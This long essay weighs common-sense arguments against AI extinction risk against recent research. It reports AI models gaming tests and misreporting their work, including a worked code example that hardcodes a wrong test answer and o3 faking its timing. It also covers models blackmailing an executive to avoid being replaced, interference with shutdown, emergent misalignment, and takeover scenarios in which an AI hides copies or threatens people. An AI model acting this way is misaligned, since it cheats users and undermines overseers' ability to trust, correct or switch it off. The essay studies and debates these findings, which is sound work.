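Another commenter on Krueger's list divided the rule about testing into two parts. The first is that good research is hard without quick feedback, which had kept the commenter away from AI safety for years. The second is to trust only what someone has already verified. This doesn't work for warnings about the future, because people sometimes have to act before they can find out whether a warning is true.

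General rules matter less once there is specific evidence. Most lumps are harmless, so there is good reason not to panic about one, but that doesn't justify ignoring the biopsy. Krueger thought AI researchers should not refuse to listen when someone they respect presents the case for AI risk well. He was less sure that they owed it any attention if they had only seen a few headlines about Elon Musk.

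## What follows from being clever, being a tool or having an off switch

Rules of thumb help people decide whether an argument is worth considering, but to judge the argument, they have to check whether its conclusion follows from its premises. People can largely evaluate four of the common-sense arguments by reasoning alone: "too smart to be that dumb", "only a tool", "we can unplug it" and "cleverness is not power".

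### Understanding people and doing what they want

Someone who says a superintelligence would be too smart to be that dumb could mean that it would never misunderstand people so badly, that it would understand people and therefore do what they want, or that it would realise its goal was not worth pursuing.

The claim about misunderstanding is the easiest to defend. In Nick Bostrom's best-known example, a company gives an AI the goal of making as many paperclips as possible, and the AI turns the world into paperclips, people included. Pinker (2026), in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, still calls this scenario preposterous. He is right if the story requires the AI to think that its owners wanted this, because an AI that can outwit every government can also work out what the company wants.

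But an AI could understand people well and still be dangerous. Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, quotes *AI 2027*, a forecast that Scott Alexander helped to write. In one of its endings, a superintelligent AI waits until people believe they have solved alignment. It cures most diseases and ends poverty, then kills almost everyone with biological weapons because they are in its way. Pinker is sceptical of such forecasts, but the AI in this one would have to understand people very well to deceive them for so long.

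The claim that an AI would do what people want because it understood them assumes that it would also want to help them. A con artist on the phone knows that a pensioner wants to keep her savings, and uses that knowledge to take them. Understanding people makes a system better at both helping and deceiving them. To predict which it will do, we need to know its goals.

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis generalizes this point, holding that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step on the way. A man running for a train may have the final goal of seeing his daughter and the instrumental goal of catching the train. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, an agent could sit at almost any point. Pinker comes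 close to accepting the thesis when he remarks that being smart is not the same as wanting something.

The orthogonality thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and motives are possible, not how likely they are. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, separates the claim that very few combinations are impossible from the much stronger claim that a highly intelligent system is almost equally likely to have any set of motives. Someone could accept the weaker claim and still expect most clever AI systems to be friendly, perhaps because their makers try hard to make them so. The thesis therefore counters the view that a clever AI must be good, but it gives no reason to expect a bad one.

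The philosopher Peter Railton has suggested that clever systems might tend to be good because learning moral values and learning to respond to the rest of the world may depend on each other. He cites the cognitive deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, an AI would pick up moral abilities as it became intelligent. The philosopher Leonard Dung discusses this argument in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* and replies that having an ability doesn't give anyone a motive to use it, so a superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and still not care what it ought to do.

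Dung also thinks that the way developers train AI supports the thesis. In reinforcement learning, they reward a system for certain results, and it gets better at producing them. They can reward almost anything, including the score in a video game, and some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by going round in circles. Skill and goal seem to vary independently in such cases. However, Dung leaves open whether training with just any reward could produce the much wider abilities of a superintelligence. If some abilities come only with particular goals, AI systems will have a narrower range of goals than the thesis implies.

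### Two senses of intelligence

Perhaps a superintelligence would recognise that turning the universe into paperclips is pointless. Müller and Cannon (2021) give the most careful defence of this idea in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. They reduce the case for AI risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and that people would not be able to control it. The second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon accept both premises but think that each uses "intelligence" in a different sense, so the conclusion doesn't follow.

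People who expect superintelligence usually picture a much greater version of human intelligence. Müller and Cannon call this general intelligence, and they point out that it includes the ability to ask whether a goal is a good one. Someone brought up to count grains of sand could one day wonder why, and stop. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a given goal. A system with only this ability would never question its goal, but Müller and Cannon doubt that it would be dangerous in the way the argument requires. AlphaZero, for example, plays chess and Go far better than any human but knows nothing about the world beyond the board.

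They accept that AI with only instrumental intelligence could still do very significant damage if people design or use it badly.

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) thinks instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that it is hard to name any kind of thinking that wouldn't serve one goal or another. A system whose goal is to make paperclips would have reason to study physics, politics and even ethics, if only to predict what people will do. On this view, AlphaZero is harmless because it deals only with board games, and a system that pursued its goal just as blindly across every subject could be very dangerous.

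Häggström agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its goal but doubts that it would change that goal. To decide whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal than making paperclips, a system built to make paperclips needs a standard of comparison, and the only one it has is the number of paperclips. Switching goals would lead to fewer paperclips, so it doesn't switch. People sometimes reason similarly. Most parents would refuse a painless operation that made them stop loving their children and take up an absorbing hobby instead, even if they knew they would be perfectly content afterwards.

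Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maker and offers it a deal. If the paperclip maker adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of 100 million billion paperclips. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paperclip it comes across. The paperclip maker changes its goal because doing so will result in more paperclips.

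Müller and Cannon object that the line between what such a system would and would not realise is arbitrary. They ask why a superintelligence that plays Go should be able to work out that it can't win if someone turns it off, but not that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. Häggström answers that it could consider both ideas without accepting both. A more intelligent system is less likely to believe false claims, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better is also false when the number of wins is the same either way.

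Häggström's reply works only for a system that has a fixed final goal and judges everything by it. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip maker couldn't see that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that paperclips would then never have been its real goal, which he admits is a little circular. We could explain away any change of heart that way. Dung compares an AI's final goal to the human drives for food and oxygen, which people don't reason themselves out of. But people do go on hunger strike for causes they believe in.

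So the case for AI risk doesn't rest on a play on words, because a system could be dangerous with instrumental intelligence alone. But Häggström doesn't show that real AI systems will have goals as rigid as a paperclip maker's. That depends on how developers build and train them, not on how we define intelligence.

### If there are moral truths to discover

According to Häggström, a superintelligence could reason itself out of a terrible goal only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and knowing them makes the agent act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and accepts that most of his argument fails if it holds.

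Many philosophers accept parts of this argument. Dung cites a 2020 survey of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is. About 65% accepted or leaned towards moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something has a reason or a motive to do it. If the two views were unrelated, about 27% would hold both. Dung thinks moral realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the real share is probably lower.

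Even internalism may not help. Most internalists accept that a professor of ethics could give excellent moral advice and never feel any urge to follow it. They only deny that she would be sincerely making moral judgements. Similarly, Dung argues, if a superintelligence called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it hadn't meant what it said. For people to be safe, learning about morality would have to change what the system does, and a theory about what counts as a moral judgement doesn't support that causal claim.

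Even an AI that acted on objective morality might not spare humanity. If only total pleasure counts morally, a superintelligence would have reason to turn as much matter as possible into whatever feels the most pleasure per kilogram, which is unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom has suggested a compromise that would leave the Milky Way to people and other animals and use almost all the rest of the accessible universe to produce pleasure.

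This version of "too smart to be that dumb" has not been refuted, but it supports less optimism than people might hope. If someone puts the risk from AI at 10% before considering moral truths, then decides there is a 20% chance that a superintelligence would discover morality, act on it and find that it protects humans, their estimate should fall to 8%. To get it below 1%, they would have to be more than 90% confident that several claims philosophers have disputed for centuries are all true. Häggström is sceptical of the Tall Order, and he puts the risk over the next 100 years at around 10%.

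### Tools by definition and tools by design

Calling AI "only a tool" can be a definition or a prediction. If tools by definition have no wants, and AI is a tool, then AI has no wants, whatever it does. The prediction is that AI systems will not pursue aims that nobody gave them. This doesn't follow from the definition, because a thing without wants can still work towards an end, as a chess program works towards checkmate. Dung avoids arguing over words by using "goal" to mean a pattern in how a system behaves.

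The prediction is more plausible for some kinds of AI than for others. In supervised learning, a system learns from examples of correct answers and gets no reward for achieving anything in the world. Dung mentions the philosopher Patrick Butlin's claim that systems trained only this way cannot have goals. But that claim would not cover commercial language models, because their developers also use reinforcement learning.

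The tool argument is most useful as a proposal to build AI that stays a tool. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares assume that nobody will soon be able to build smarter-than-human AI that lacks the ability to develop and pursue long-term goals. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* objects that they barely argue for this assumption. If engineers could make a superintelligence that did nothing but answer questions honestly, people could ask it how to cure a disease without giving it control of a laboratory.

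Even then, the system would remain a tool only if nobody turned it into an agent. A user could ask it what to do next, do it, report the result and ask again, and would probably soon write a program to carry out the answers automatically. Companies already sell agents because customers would often rather have a task done than read instructions for doing it. Calling advanced AI a tool therefore doesn't settle whether it will remain one, since that depends partly on what people choose to build.

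### When a machine has reason to keep its off switch

"We can unplug it" is a complete answer for most machines, because they do nothing to prevent it. But instrumental convergence gives a more capable machine a reason to prevent it, since a system like the Go player can't win if it is off. The machine
doesn't need a survival instinct to have that reason, so LeCun and Zador's point that AI never evolved one doesn't rule out resistance to being unplugged.

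That reason is not always decisive, though. *The Off-Switch Game*, a 2017 paper by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, presents a mathematical model of a system that is designed to satisfy its user's preferences but is uncertain what they are. The system can take a proposed action at once, switch itself off, or defer by showing the user its plan and letting them approve it or press the switch. Switching off has a value of 0.

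For example, say that the system is 95% sure that its action is worth +10 to the human and 5% sure that it is worth −20. If it acts at once, it can expect

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × (−20) = 8.5.

If it defers to a human who never makes mistakes, the human will stop the action whenever it is bad. The −20 becomes 0, and the system can expect

0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5.

The system does better by leaving the switch alone, because the human knows something that it doesn't. It gains exactly the harm that it avoids, which is 5% of 20. But if the human wrongly stops 20% of the good actions, while still stopping every bad one, deferring is worth only

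0.95 × 0.8 × 10 = 7.6.

Acting at once now has a higher expected value for the system. At this level of confidence, the system has reason to defer only if the human stops fewer than about 10.5% of good actions.

How much human error the system should tolerate depends on how sure it is:

| System's confidence that the action is good | Acting at once | Deferring to a faultless human | Deferring to a human who stops 20% of good actions | Error rate at which deferring stops being worthwhile |
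|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4.0 | 8.0 | 6.4 | 50% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 7.6 | 10.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 7.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10.0 | 10.0 | 8.0 | 0% |

A system that is unsure what its users want should defer even to a fairly error-prone supervisor. A system that is completely sure gains nothing by deferring to a perfect supervisor, and it loses by deferring to one who makes mistakes. This is a problem because people are most likely to need the off switch when a system is confident and wrong. A system that learns more about its users over the years may also become more confident, and so have less reason to defer just as it becomes more capable.

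People also fail to stop bad actions. If the human in the example never stopped a good action but missed half of the bad ones, deferring would be worth 9.0. If the human missed all of them, perhaps because the plan was too complicated to follow, deferring would be worth 8.5, the same as acting at once.

The game also assumes that the system cares about what is good for the human. A system that cared only about making paperclips might know that its owner would press the switch, but for its goal, that would only mean fewer paperclips. Understanding people would help it get around the switch, and being unsure of what they want would give it no reason to leave the switch alone. The game therefore supports a modest version of the common-sense argument, that developers can give some systems a reason to accept being switched off, but not the usual version, that the switch protects people just by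 being there.

The common-sense argument also assumes that people will notice the danger and act in time. In 2016, Eric Schmidt, then the chairman of Google's parent company, asked, "Don't you think humans would notice this happening?" *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk et al., 2025) gives several reasons why people might not notice, or why noticing might not be enough. A superintelligence could hide copies of itself in many places, so deleting one might not stop it. It could threaten people who tried to shut it down. It might also be running so much of the power grid or the banking system that shutting it down would cause chaos. By 2023, Schmidt had changed his mind about the risk, though he was mostly worried about people misusing AI.

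These replies depend on the machine already being far cleverer than its owners and having had time to prepare. They are much less convincing for a system that is only a little too capable, runs in one data centre and makes mistakes when it tries to hide. Switching off such a system may work very well.

### From cleverness to power

In his post of 10 September 2026, Gary Marcus grants for the sake of argument that machines want to take over the world, that they are superintelligent and that nobody can unplug them. He still asks how this would kill every human being, and says he has never seen anyone who warns about extinction answer with "nuance and sophistication". He thinks these people underestimate humanity and know nothing about how war works, even though they are predicting the biggest war of all. The journalist Josh Marshall agrees in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers,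 With Questions From Gary Marcus* that most AI insiders who fear extinction know very little about the fields in which they expect it to begin.

Marcus's question is fair. Killing everyone is much harder than killing most people, because the survivors could be anywhere. *AI 2027* has only half a sentence about drones killing the people in bunkers and submarines. A *Lawfare* article about Yudkowsky and Soares's book also treats it as an open question whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

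But people can correctly predict that they would lose without knowing how it would happen. A beginner can safely predict that a chess grandmaster will beat them, even though they can't predict the moves. Not knowing how wars work is also a poor reason to be confident that humans would win one. AI risk also includes a gradual loss of control like the one Grace describes, and a general's expertise would help little in judging that. Marcus's argument is most convincing for the years up to 2030, the period he had in mind, because a machine that needs factories and weapons also needs time to get them.

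Richard Hanania makes a good objection to the comparison with chess in *Can a Paperclip Maximizer Overthrow the CCP?*, written when ChatGPT was new. He points out that a program can practise chess by playing against itself because the simulated game is identical to the real one. Nobody has a simulation of the world that accurate. An AI would have to test its model of politics on real countries, and for that it would need some of the power it was trying to gain. Hanania, who trained in law and political science, calls himself a complete novice on AI and puts little confidence in his argument.

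Societies are also hard to model because the number of relationships grows much faster than the number of people. Three guests at a party form three pairs, six form 15, and a hundred form 4,950.

Hanania's main argument is that extra intelligence is useful for surprisingly few problems. Some problems are so easy that more intelligence adds nothing. Once someone understands why 5 × 5 = 25, being a genius doesn't help them understand it any better. Other problems, such as predicting the size of the world economy in 2250, are so hard that a genius does little better than a fairly bright person. In his most extreme example, Hanania thinks no amount of intelligence would persuade Xi Jinping to resign, move to America and dream of playing football for the Kansas City Chiefs. He suggests that people overrate intelligence because they pay most attention to the narrow range of things that some humans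 can do and others can't.

Pinker has similarly argued that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only through observation and experiment. Alexander replies that he doesn't need a theory of unlimited intelligence. GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in the ordinary sense of the word, later models will be more intelligent still, and nobody has given a compelling reason why progress should stop just short of human ability. He adds that the models best at translation also tend to be best at writing sonnets and forecasting political events. If so, AI may improve even at some of the messy problems Hanania has in mind.

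We also can't easily tell which problems are too hard. Alexander recalls that GPT-3 had trouble working out how many trophies were on a table after someone added one to the two already there. In 2026, an internal OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. But mathematics is a favourable case because it requires no experiments and nobody's permission. An AI that can solve equations that no human can might still be unable to predict a coup.

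One of Hanania's readers replied that an AI might not have to manipulate anybody, because it could make scientific discoveries and take control by force, for example with an engineered disease. This answers Hanania's point about politics but not his point about experiments, since inventing a weapon usually involves laboratory experiments.

Hanania also considers an AI that has no grand plan and takes one opportunity after another. It might first avoid being switched off, then gain control of its company, then a country. He thinks it would probably fail at some point, because each step is harder than the last and gives people more time to respond, perhaps with other AI systems. If its chances of success at five successive steps were 90%, 70%, 50%, 30% and 10%, it would complete all five only about 1% of the time.

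But success at one step can make the next one easier. A company's second billion dollars is easier to make than its first. With an 80% chance at every step, the AI would succeed about 33% of the time, and it would get more than one try if people kept building such systems. The argument therefore depends on whether power grows faster than the resistance to it. Hanania gives good reasons to doubt that an AI could conquer the world through cleverness alone, but they don't apply as well to AI systems that people have already put in charge of money, factories or weapons.

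### The people who would have to let it happen

If an AI can't simply seize power, people may have to give it power. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct two popular arguments that start from this idea and find both unconvincing. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, but readers can check the reasoning for themselves.

The "human frailty" argument is that AI could threaten humanity only with the help of ordinary human failings, such as carelessness, greed and believing the hype. On this view, people already have good reasons to work on those failings, and doing so will also prevent an AI catastrophe, so there is little need to spend much on studying superintelligence or AI takeovers. This is mainly an argument about priorities, so someone could accept it and still think that the danger is large.

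Swoboda and colleagues agree that tackling familiar failings would prevent a lot of harm, but they don't think it makes research on takeovers unnecessary. Society can do both, and people may have to study takeovers to find out which failings matter most.

They also question whether every catastrophe would involve a human failing. Several research groups might each do something sensible, and the combination might be dangerous. A defender could reply that failing to coordinate is a human failing too. But if we trace every accident to somebody's lack of foresight, the claim becomes true of all technology, and we learn nothing about AI from it. People may also be unable to overcome their failings well enough. Hinton and LeCun, both leading experts, disagree so radically about the risk that at least one of them must be badly wrong, which is some reason to doubt that humanity will judge it correctly.

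The "checkpoints" argument is that people will have many chances to stop a dangerous AI. They can refuse to build it, to automate the whole economy, or to give it access to weapons. Until the economy is fully automated, AI will depend on humans for its electricity and chips. Swoboda and colleagues quote the AI researcher Blake Richards and his co-authors, who infer that a superintelligence would want to preserve humanity, much as people need the plants that produce their oxygen.

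This dependence could give people valuable time, but it would protect them only while it lasted. An AI that needed human workers would not need all eight billion people, or need them to be free. Swoboda and colleagues add that a superintelligence might get around the later checkpoints by making money on the financial markets, persuading people to help it, and hacking into weapons it was not meant to control.

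Swoboda and colleagues get this result partly from their definition, however. They follow Bostrom in defining a superintelligence as something that greatly outperforms people in virtually every field, which already includes finance, persuasion and hacking. Hanania asked whether being that good at everything is possible, and whether it would be enough. The later checkpoints may work much better than Swoboda and colleagues suggest against AI that is brilliant at some things and mediocre at others.

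They think people have the best chance of stopping a superintelligence before anyone builds it, which is also Pinker's advice. To follow it, people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous. That may be difficult, because new abilities have sometimes appeared in AI models without warning and developers understand little about how their models work. Everyone capable of building a superintelligence would also have to hold back, because a company that stops alone may only let a competitor build it first. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on the most powerful AI systems in 2023, no leading laboratory joined it.

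## How models behave in laboratory tests

Researchers can test two of the common-sense arguments on existing AI models. The "too smart to be that dumb" argument implies that a clever system does what people mean. If that is right, more capable models should cheat on their tasks less often, and any cheating should happen because they misunderstood the user. If AI is only a tool, models should not pursue aims that nobody gave them.

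If good sense comes with intelligence, models should at least show more of it as they improve. Tests of existing models are therefore relevant to Steven Pinker's argument, though sceptics could object that he was writing about superintelligence and that no existing model is clever enough to test his claim.

### How a model games a task

Specification gaming means satisfying the literal measure of a task while defeating its purpose. People do it too. For example, call centre staff who are paid by the number of calls they finish may hang up on difficult customers. When a model learns specification gaming because it earns a reward in training, researchers call it reward hacking.

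Suppose a user asks a model to write a program that adds up the prices in a shopping basket, and supplies three tests. To pass, the program must return 5 for prices of 2 and 3, 10 for a single price of 10, and 9 for prices of 4 and 4. The last test contains a typo.

1. The model writes a program that adds the prices. It passes the first two tests and fails the third, because 4 + 4 = 8.
2. The model receives an automatic report that the third test expected 9 and got 8.
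3. The model could now tell the user that the test is wrong. Instead, it adds an exception for that one basket:

   ```
   def total(prices):
       if prices == [4, 4]:
           return 9
       return sum(prices)
   ```

4. The program passes all three tests and earns full marks. A customer who buys two items at 4 each pays 9.

In *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) ran a harder version of this experiment. They took real programming problems, changed one test in each so that it expected a wrong answer, and gave models three attempts. A model counted as gaming the task if its program passed every test, including the wrong one.

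The study also included six other settings, four of which involve office work. In one, a sales assistant can reach its quota only by recording a sale that doesn't count. In another, a model has to complete several tasks, but the file describing one of them is empty. Claude Sonnet 3.7 read the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the answers, and made up a summary of an article that wasn't there. Every leading model in the study gamed its task at least some of the time in most of the eight settings.

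### Understanding the user and cheating anyway

Early examples of specification gaming look like ignorance. The game-playing systems that collected points by going round in circles had no information about how a person would want them to play. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a different kind of case, in which METR asked OpenAI's o3 to write a very fast program for a calculation. o3 wrote a program that searched for the correct answer, which the scoring system had already worked out, and returned it. The program also disabled part of the timing, so that it seemed to take almost no time.

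METR then asked o3 whether its plan adhered to the user's intention. It put the question ten times, and o3 answered "no" every time.

Pinker expected a capable machine to work out what people mean, and current models are far better at this than the literal-minded machines in the old stories. Salib and Goldstein (2025), in *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky*, find it hard to imagine a current model recounting its user's paperclips until it has consumed the world. They credit this to training on human writing, which gives models broadly human-like behaviour. But o3 could tell what the user wanted and still did something else, an outcome that the "too smart to be that dumb" argument rules out.

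METR asked only after o3 had produced its plan, so the ten answers don't show that o3 was aware of the problem while planning. Anthropic has looked for signs of such awareness inside Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026. Its researchers examined cases in which the model broke rules or deceived someone. They regularly found that, during the act, the model showed internal activity they associate with rule-breaking or concealment. Sometimes its written reasoning contained no trace of this. The researchers picked these cases because the model had misbehaved, so the analysis can't show how common this is. Still, the prediction that models would cheat only through misunderstanding has failed.

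On some other tasks, o3 reliably answered that its shortcuts *were* what the user wanted. It may have misunderstood those tasks or been wrong about its own behaviour.

How often o3 cheated depended heavily on the task. METR found cheating in 0.7% of runs on one large collection of tasks. The rate was more than 43 times as high on another collection, which included one task where o3 cheated in every run. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second collection because it could read the whole scoring program, which made the program easier to exploit and may have prompted o3 to try.

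Telling o3 not to cheat made almost no difference on the task where METR tried it. When METR presented the same task as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 cheated in 14 of 20 attempts. METR concedes that o3 could probably have recognised this framing as artificial.

People who attempted METR's tasks could earn money for high scores, yet METR knows of only one who cheated the way the models did. But people had easier ways to cheat, such as starting their clock late, and a few did.

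METR considers the cheating fairly harmless in itself. The models described their tricks openly, and the resulting programs usually failed in obvious ways.

### Do more capable models cheat less?

METR had the impression that o3 cheated substantially more often than earlier models, but did not measure this. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models more carefully. In each pair, developers had produced the second model by giving the first extra training in reasoning, which rewards correct answers in subjects such as mathematics and programming. The second model gamed its tasks more often in all four pairs, by 32% to 170%. An increase of 170% would take a model from gaming 10% of its tasks to gaming 27%.

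On average, the training quadrupled the rate of gaming in the coding settings and raised it by 43% in the other settings. Part of the increase may reflect greater competence, since the weaker models sometimes couldn't get far enough into a complicated task to game it. The training may also have accidentally rewarded some cheating, and so taught the models to cheat as well as to reason.

Giving the same model more time to think is a cleaner test of whether thinking brings good sense. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested six models this way, and all six gamed more at high effort than at low effort. The effect was weak. The margins of error overlapped for three of the models, and every model gamed less with more thinking in at least one setting. But if the argument were right, gaming should have clearly fallen at high effort, and the researchers did not find that.

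Explicit instructions worked better than they had for METR. When the researchers told models not to use the particular trick available in each setting, gaming fell for every model except Claude Sonnet 3.7, which already rarely gamed. It fell almost to zero in the sales setting but fell much less in the coding settings. Ordinary users would probably have less success, because they can't list every trick in advance.

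Results from 2026 are kinder to the sceptics. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a report on its abilities and its behaviour in safety tests. Anthropic's cards include programming tasks that are impossible to complete honestly. *Reward Hacking*, an online summary of the card for Mythos Preview, and AllThings.How, a technology site, give these rates:

| Model | Cheated with no warning | Cheated when told not to |
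|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 45% | 37.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 45% | 12.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 37.5% | 20% |

Mythos Preview, the most capable of the three models, cheated least without a warning, while Opus 4.7 responded best to one. These rates are all multiples of 2.5%, which would be consistent with a test of only 40 attempts. If there were 40, the difference between 45% and 37.5% is three attempts and could easily be chance.

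Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 has much larger samples. In a set of programming tasks from the model's training, Mythos 5.1 cheated and got rewarded for it in about 0.06% of attempts, compared with 0.12% to 0.44% for earlier Claude models. Newer models also gave fewer false reports about their own work. The share of training attempts with a clearly false report fell from about 0.45% for the oldest model in Anthropic's comparison to 0.20% for Claude Fable 5.

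Models try to cheat far more often than they succeed. On the tasks that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent models, Anthropic's automatic checks flagged each model for attempted cheating in roughly 20% to 28% of cases, and Mythos 5.1 had the lowest rate. The low success rate may therefore be partly due to tests that are well guarded against cheating.

The same card describes how a model can learn to cheat without anyone intending it. Some training tasks, in which the model operated a computer through its screen, opened with a login page but supplied no password. Guessing something like "admin123" sometimes worked, so the training rewarded guessing. Anthropic then built new tasks with a login page, and every Claude model it tested tried to guess the password every time. In about 20% of cases, Mythos 5.1 tried something more drastic. Mythos 5.1 also cheated in about 15% of a separate set of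 new computer tasks. Anthropic found that around half of its training environments of this type rewarded cheating or made it possible, and removed them from later training until it could improve them.

Comparisons between models give mixed results. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was less well aligned than its more capable recent models, as we would expect if Pinker's argument were right. But Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's broad test of misaligned behaviour, even though Mythos did better in most of the company's hacking tests.

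The prediction that more capable models cheat less failed in 2025 but has partly held since. Greater capability may explain little of the improvement, however, because developers have been training models not to cheat. Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times to address bad behaviour. In the four pairs of models that Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared, where training mainly improved reasoning, gaming increased.

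A lower rate doesn't necessarily mean less harm, either. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview took reckless actions less often than earlier models, but that the consequences tended to be more dramatic when it did.

### Aims that nobody requested

A model can depart from its instructions in the methods it uses or the goals it pursues. An assistant that breaks into a colleague's files to finish a report is still pursuing its user's goal, while one that secretly works to gain money for itself has a goal that nobody gave it. Specification gaming shows that models choose methods nobody asked for, so it counts against the idea that AI does only what people tell it to do. Evidence that models pursue goals nobody gave them is harder to find.

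The best-known experiment, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), put 16 models, one at a time, in charge of a fictional company's email. Each model found messages showing that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed the executive in 96% of runs, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 79%. Other versions gave models a chance to leak company secrets or take an action that could lead to someone's death. Models from every major developer in the study did something harmful at least some of the time.

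Nobody had asked the models to blackmail anyone, and it appeared in their written reasoning as a deliberate strategy. But the researchers had built the situation to make blackmail tempting. Anthropic said in 2025 that it knew of no such case in real use.

Some models have also interfered with attempts to shut them down, but *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) suggests that these models may only be responding inconsistently to contradictory instructions.

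A second line of research began when Jan Betley and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-4o extra training on about 6,000 examples of computer code with hidden security flaws. On a chosen set of questions unrelated to code, it then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, whereas the original model gave none. Betley and colleagues were surprised by this result, which they call emergent misalignment. The effect almost disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for flawed code for a good reason, such as teaching a class, so the code alone doesn't explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples of an assistant that quietly harms its user.

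Researchers have since found the effect in other models. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training on risky financial data raised a Llama model's rate of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. Adjusting the model's internal activity toward honesty lowered the rate to between 20% and 25%. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues stress in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) that the misalignment is broad but uneven, with some questions producing much worse answers than others. They could partly predict these differences from the model's internal activity before the harmful training.

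Specification gaming can also cause emergent misalignment. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses for its own models. As the model learned to cheat, it became misaligned in other, much more serious ways. This suggests that specification gaming, which METR considers mostly annoying, could have worse side effects. The experiment doesn't show how often this would happen by accident, because the researchers supplied the information about cheating.

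These results are evidence against the claim that a tool only does what its makers put into it, because nobody trained GPT-4o to talk about enslaving people. They are weaker evidence that the model has an aim. Most of the misaligned answers were opinions or bad advice, and a model can give one sinister answer without working towards a goal.

The strongest evidence for the tool argument comes from researchers' searches for misaligned goals in models. Anthropic found no significant evidence of coherent misaligned goals in Mythos Preview. When it monitored its employees' use of Fable 5.1, the same model as Mythos 5.1 with extra safeguards, it found rare cases where the model got around restrictions, but the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no independent goal that Anthropic could detect. So far, the tool argument has been wrong about how models carry out tasks but mostly right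 that they have no goals of their own. Salib and Goldstein warn that this could change, because training for correct answers relies less on imitating people and might pull models away from human-like goals.

### Lessons from a chimpanzee

In the 1960s, two researchers taught sign language to a chimpanzee called Washoe. She learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird". By 1978, many scientists believed apes were on the verge of language. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded his own chimpanzee, Nim, counted every sign, and discovered that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" consisted almost entirely of repeated requests for an orange.

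Summerfield and colleagues, of the UK government's AI Security Institute, think research on AI "scheming" (pursuing misaligned goals covertly and strategically) has repeated some of these mistakes. They criticise the research for relying on anecdotes, lacking comparison groups, having no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and describing results in exaggerated language.

One example from Summerfield and colleagues is a widely repeated story about GPT-4, which pretended to be blind so that a worker hired online would solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots. People who retell it often leave out that a researcher suggested using the hiring site and did the browsing for the model. In another example, researchers reported that models "hacked" a chess program, but their definition of hacking included surprising moves, which might have just been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept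 the finding for o3, which tried to rewrite the position on the board in 74% of its games.

Summerfield and colleagues have similar doubts about the blackmail experiment. Anthropic acknowledges in its supplementary material that the scenario ruled out other ways for the model to reach its goal and put it under heavy pressure. A model trained on thousands of thrillers may predict how such a plot usually continues. They compare the model to an actor who can play a gangster convincingly, even when improvising, without being any more likely to hurt people offstage.

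Researchers could test how much the sinister story matters by keeping the conflict but giving it a harmless subject. For example, they could instruct a model to recommend one dessert while telling it that another is better. If the model went back and forth between the two, people wouldn't consider it a threat to humanity.

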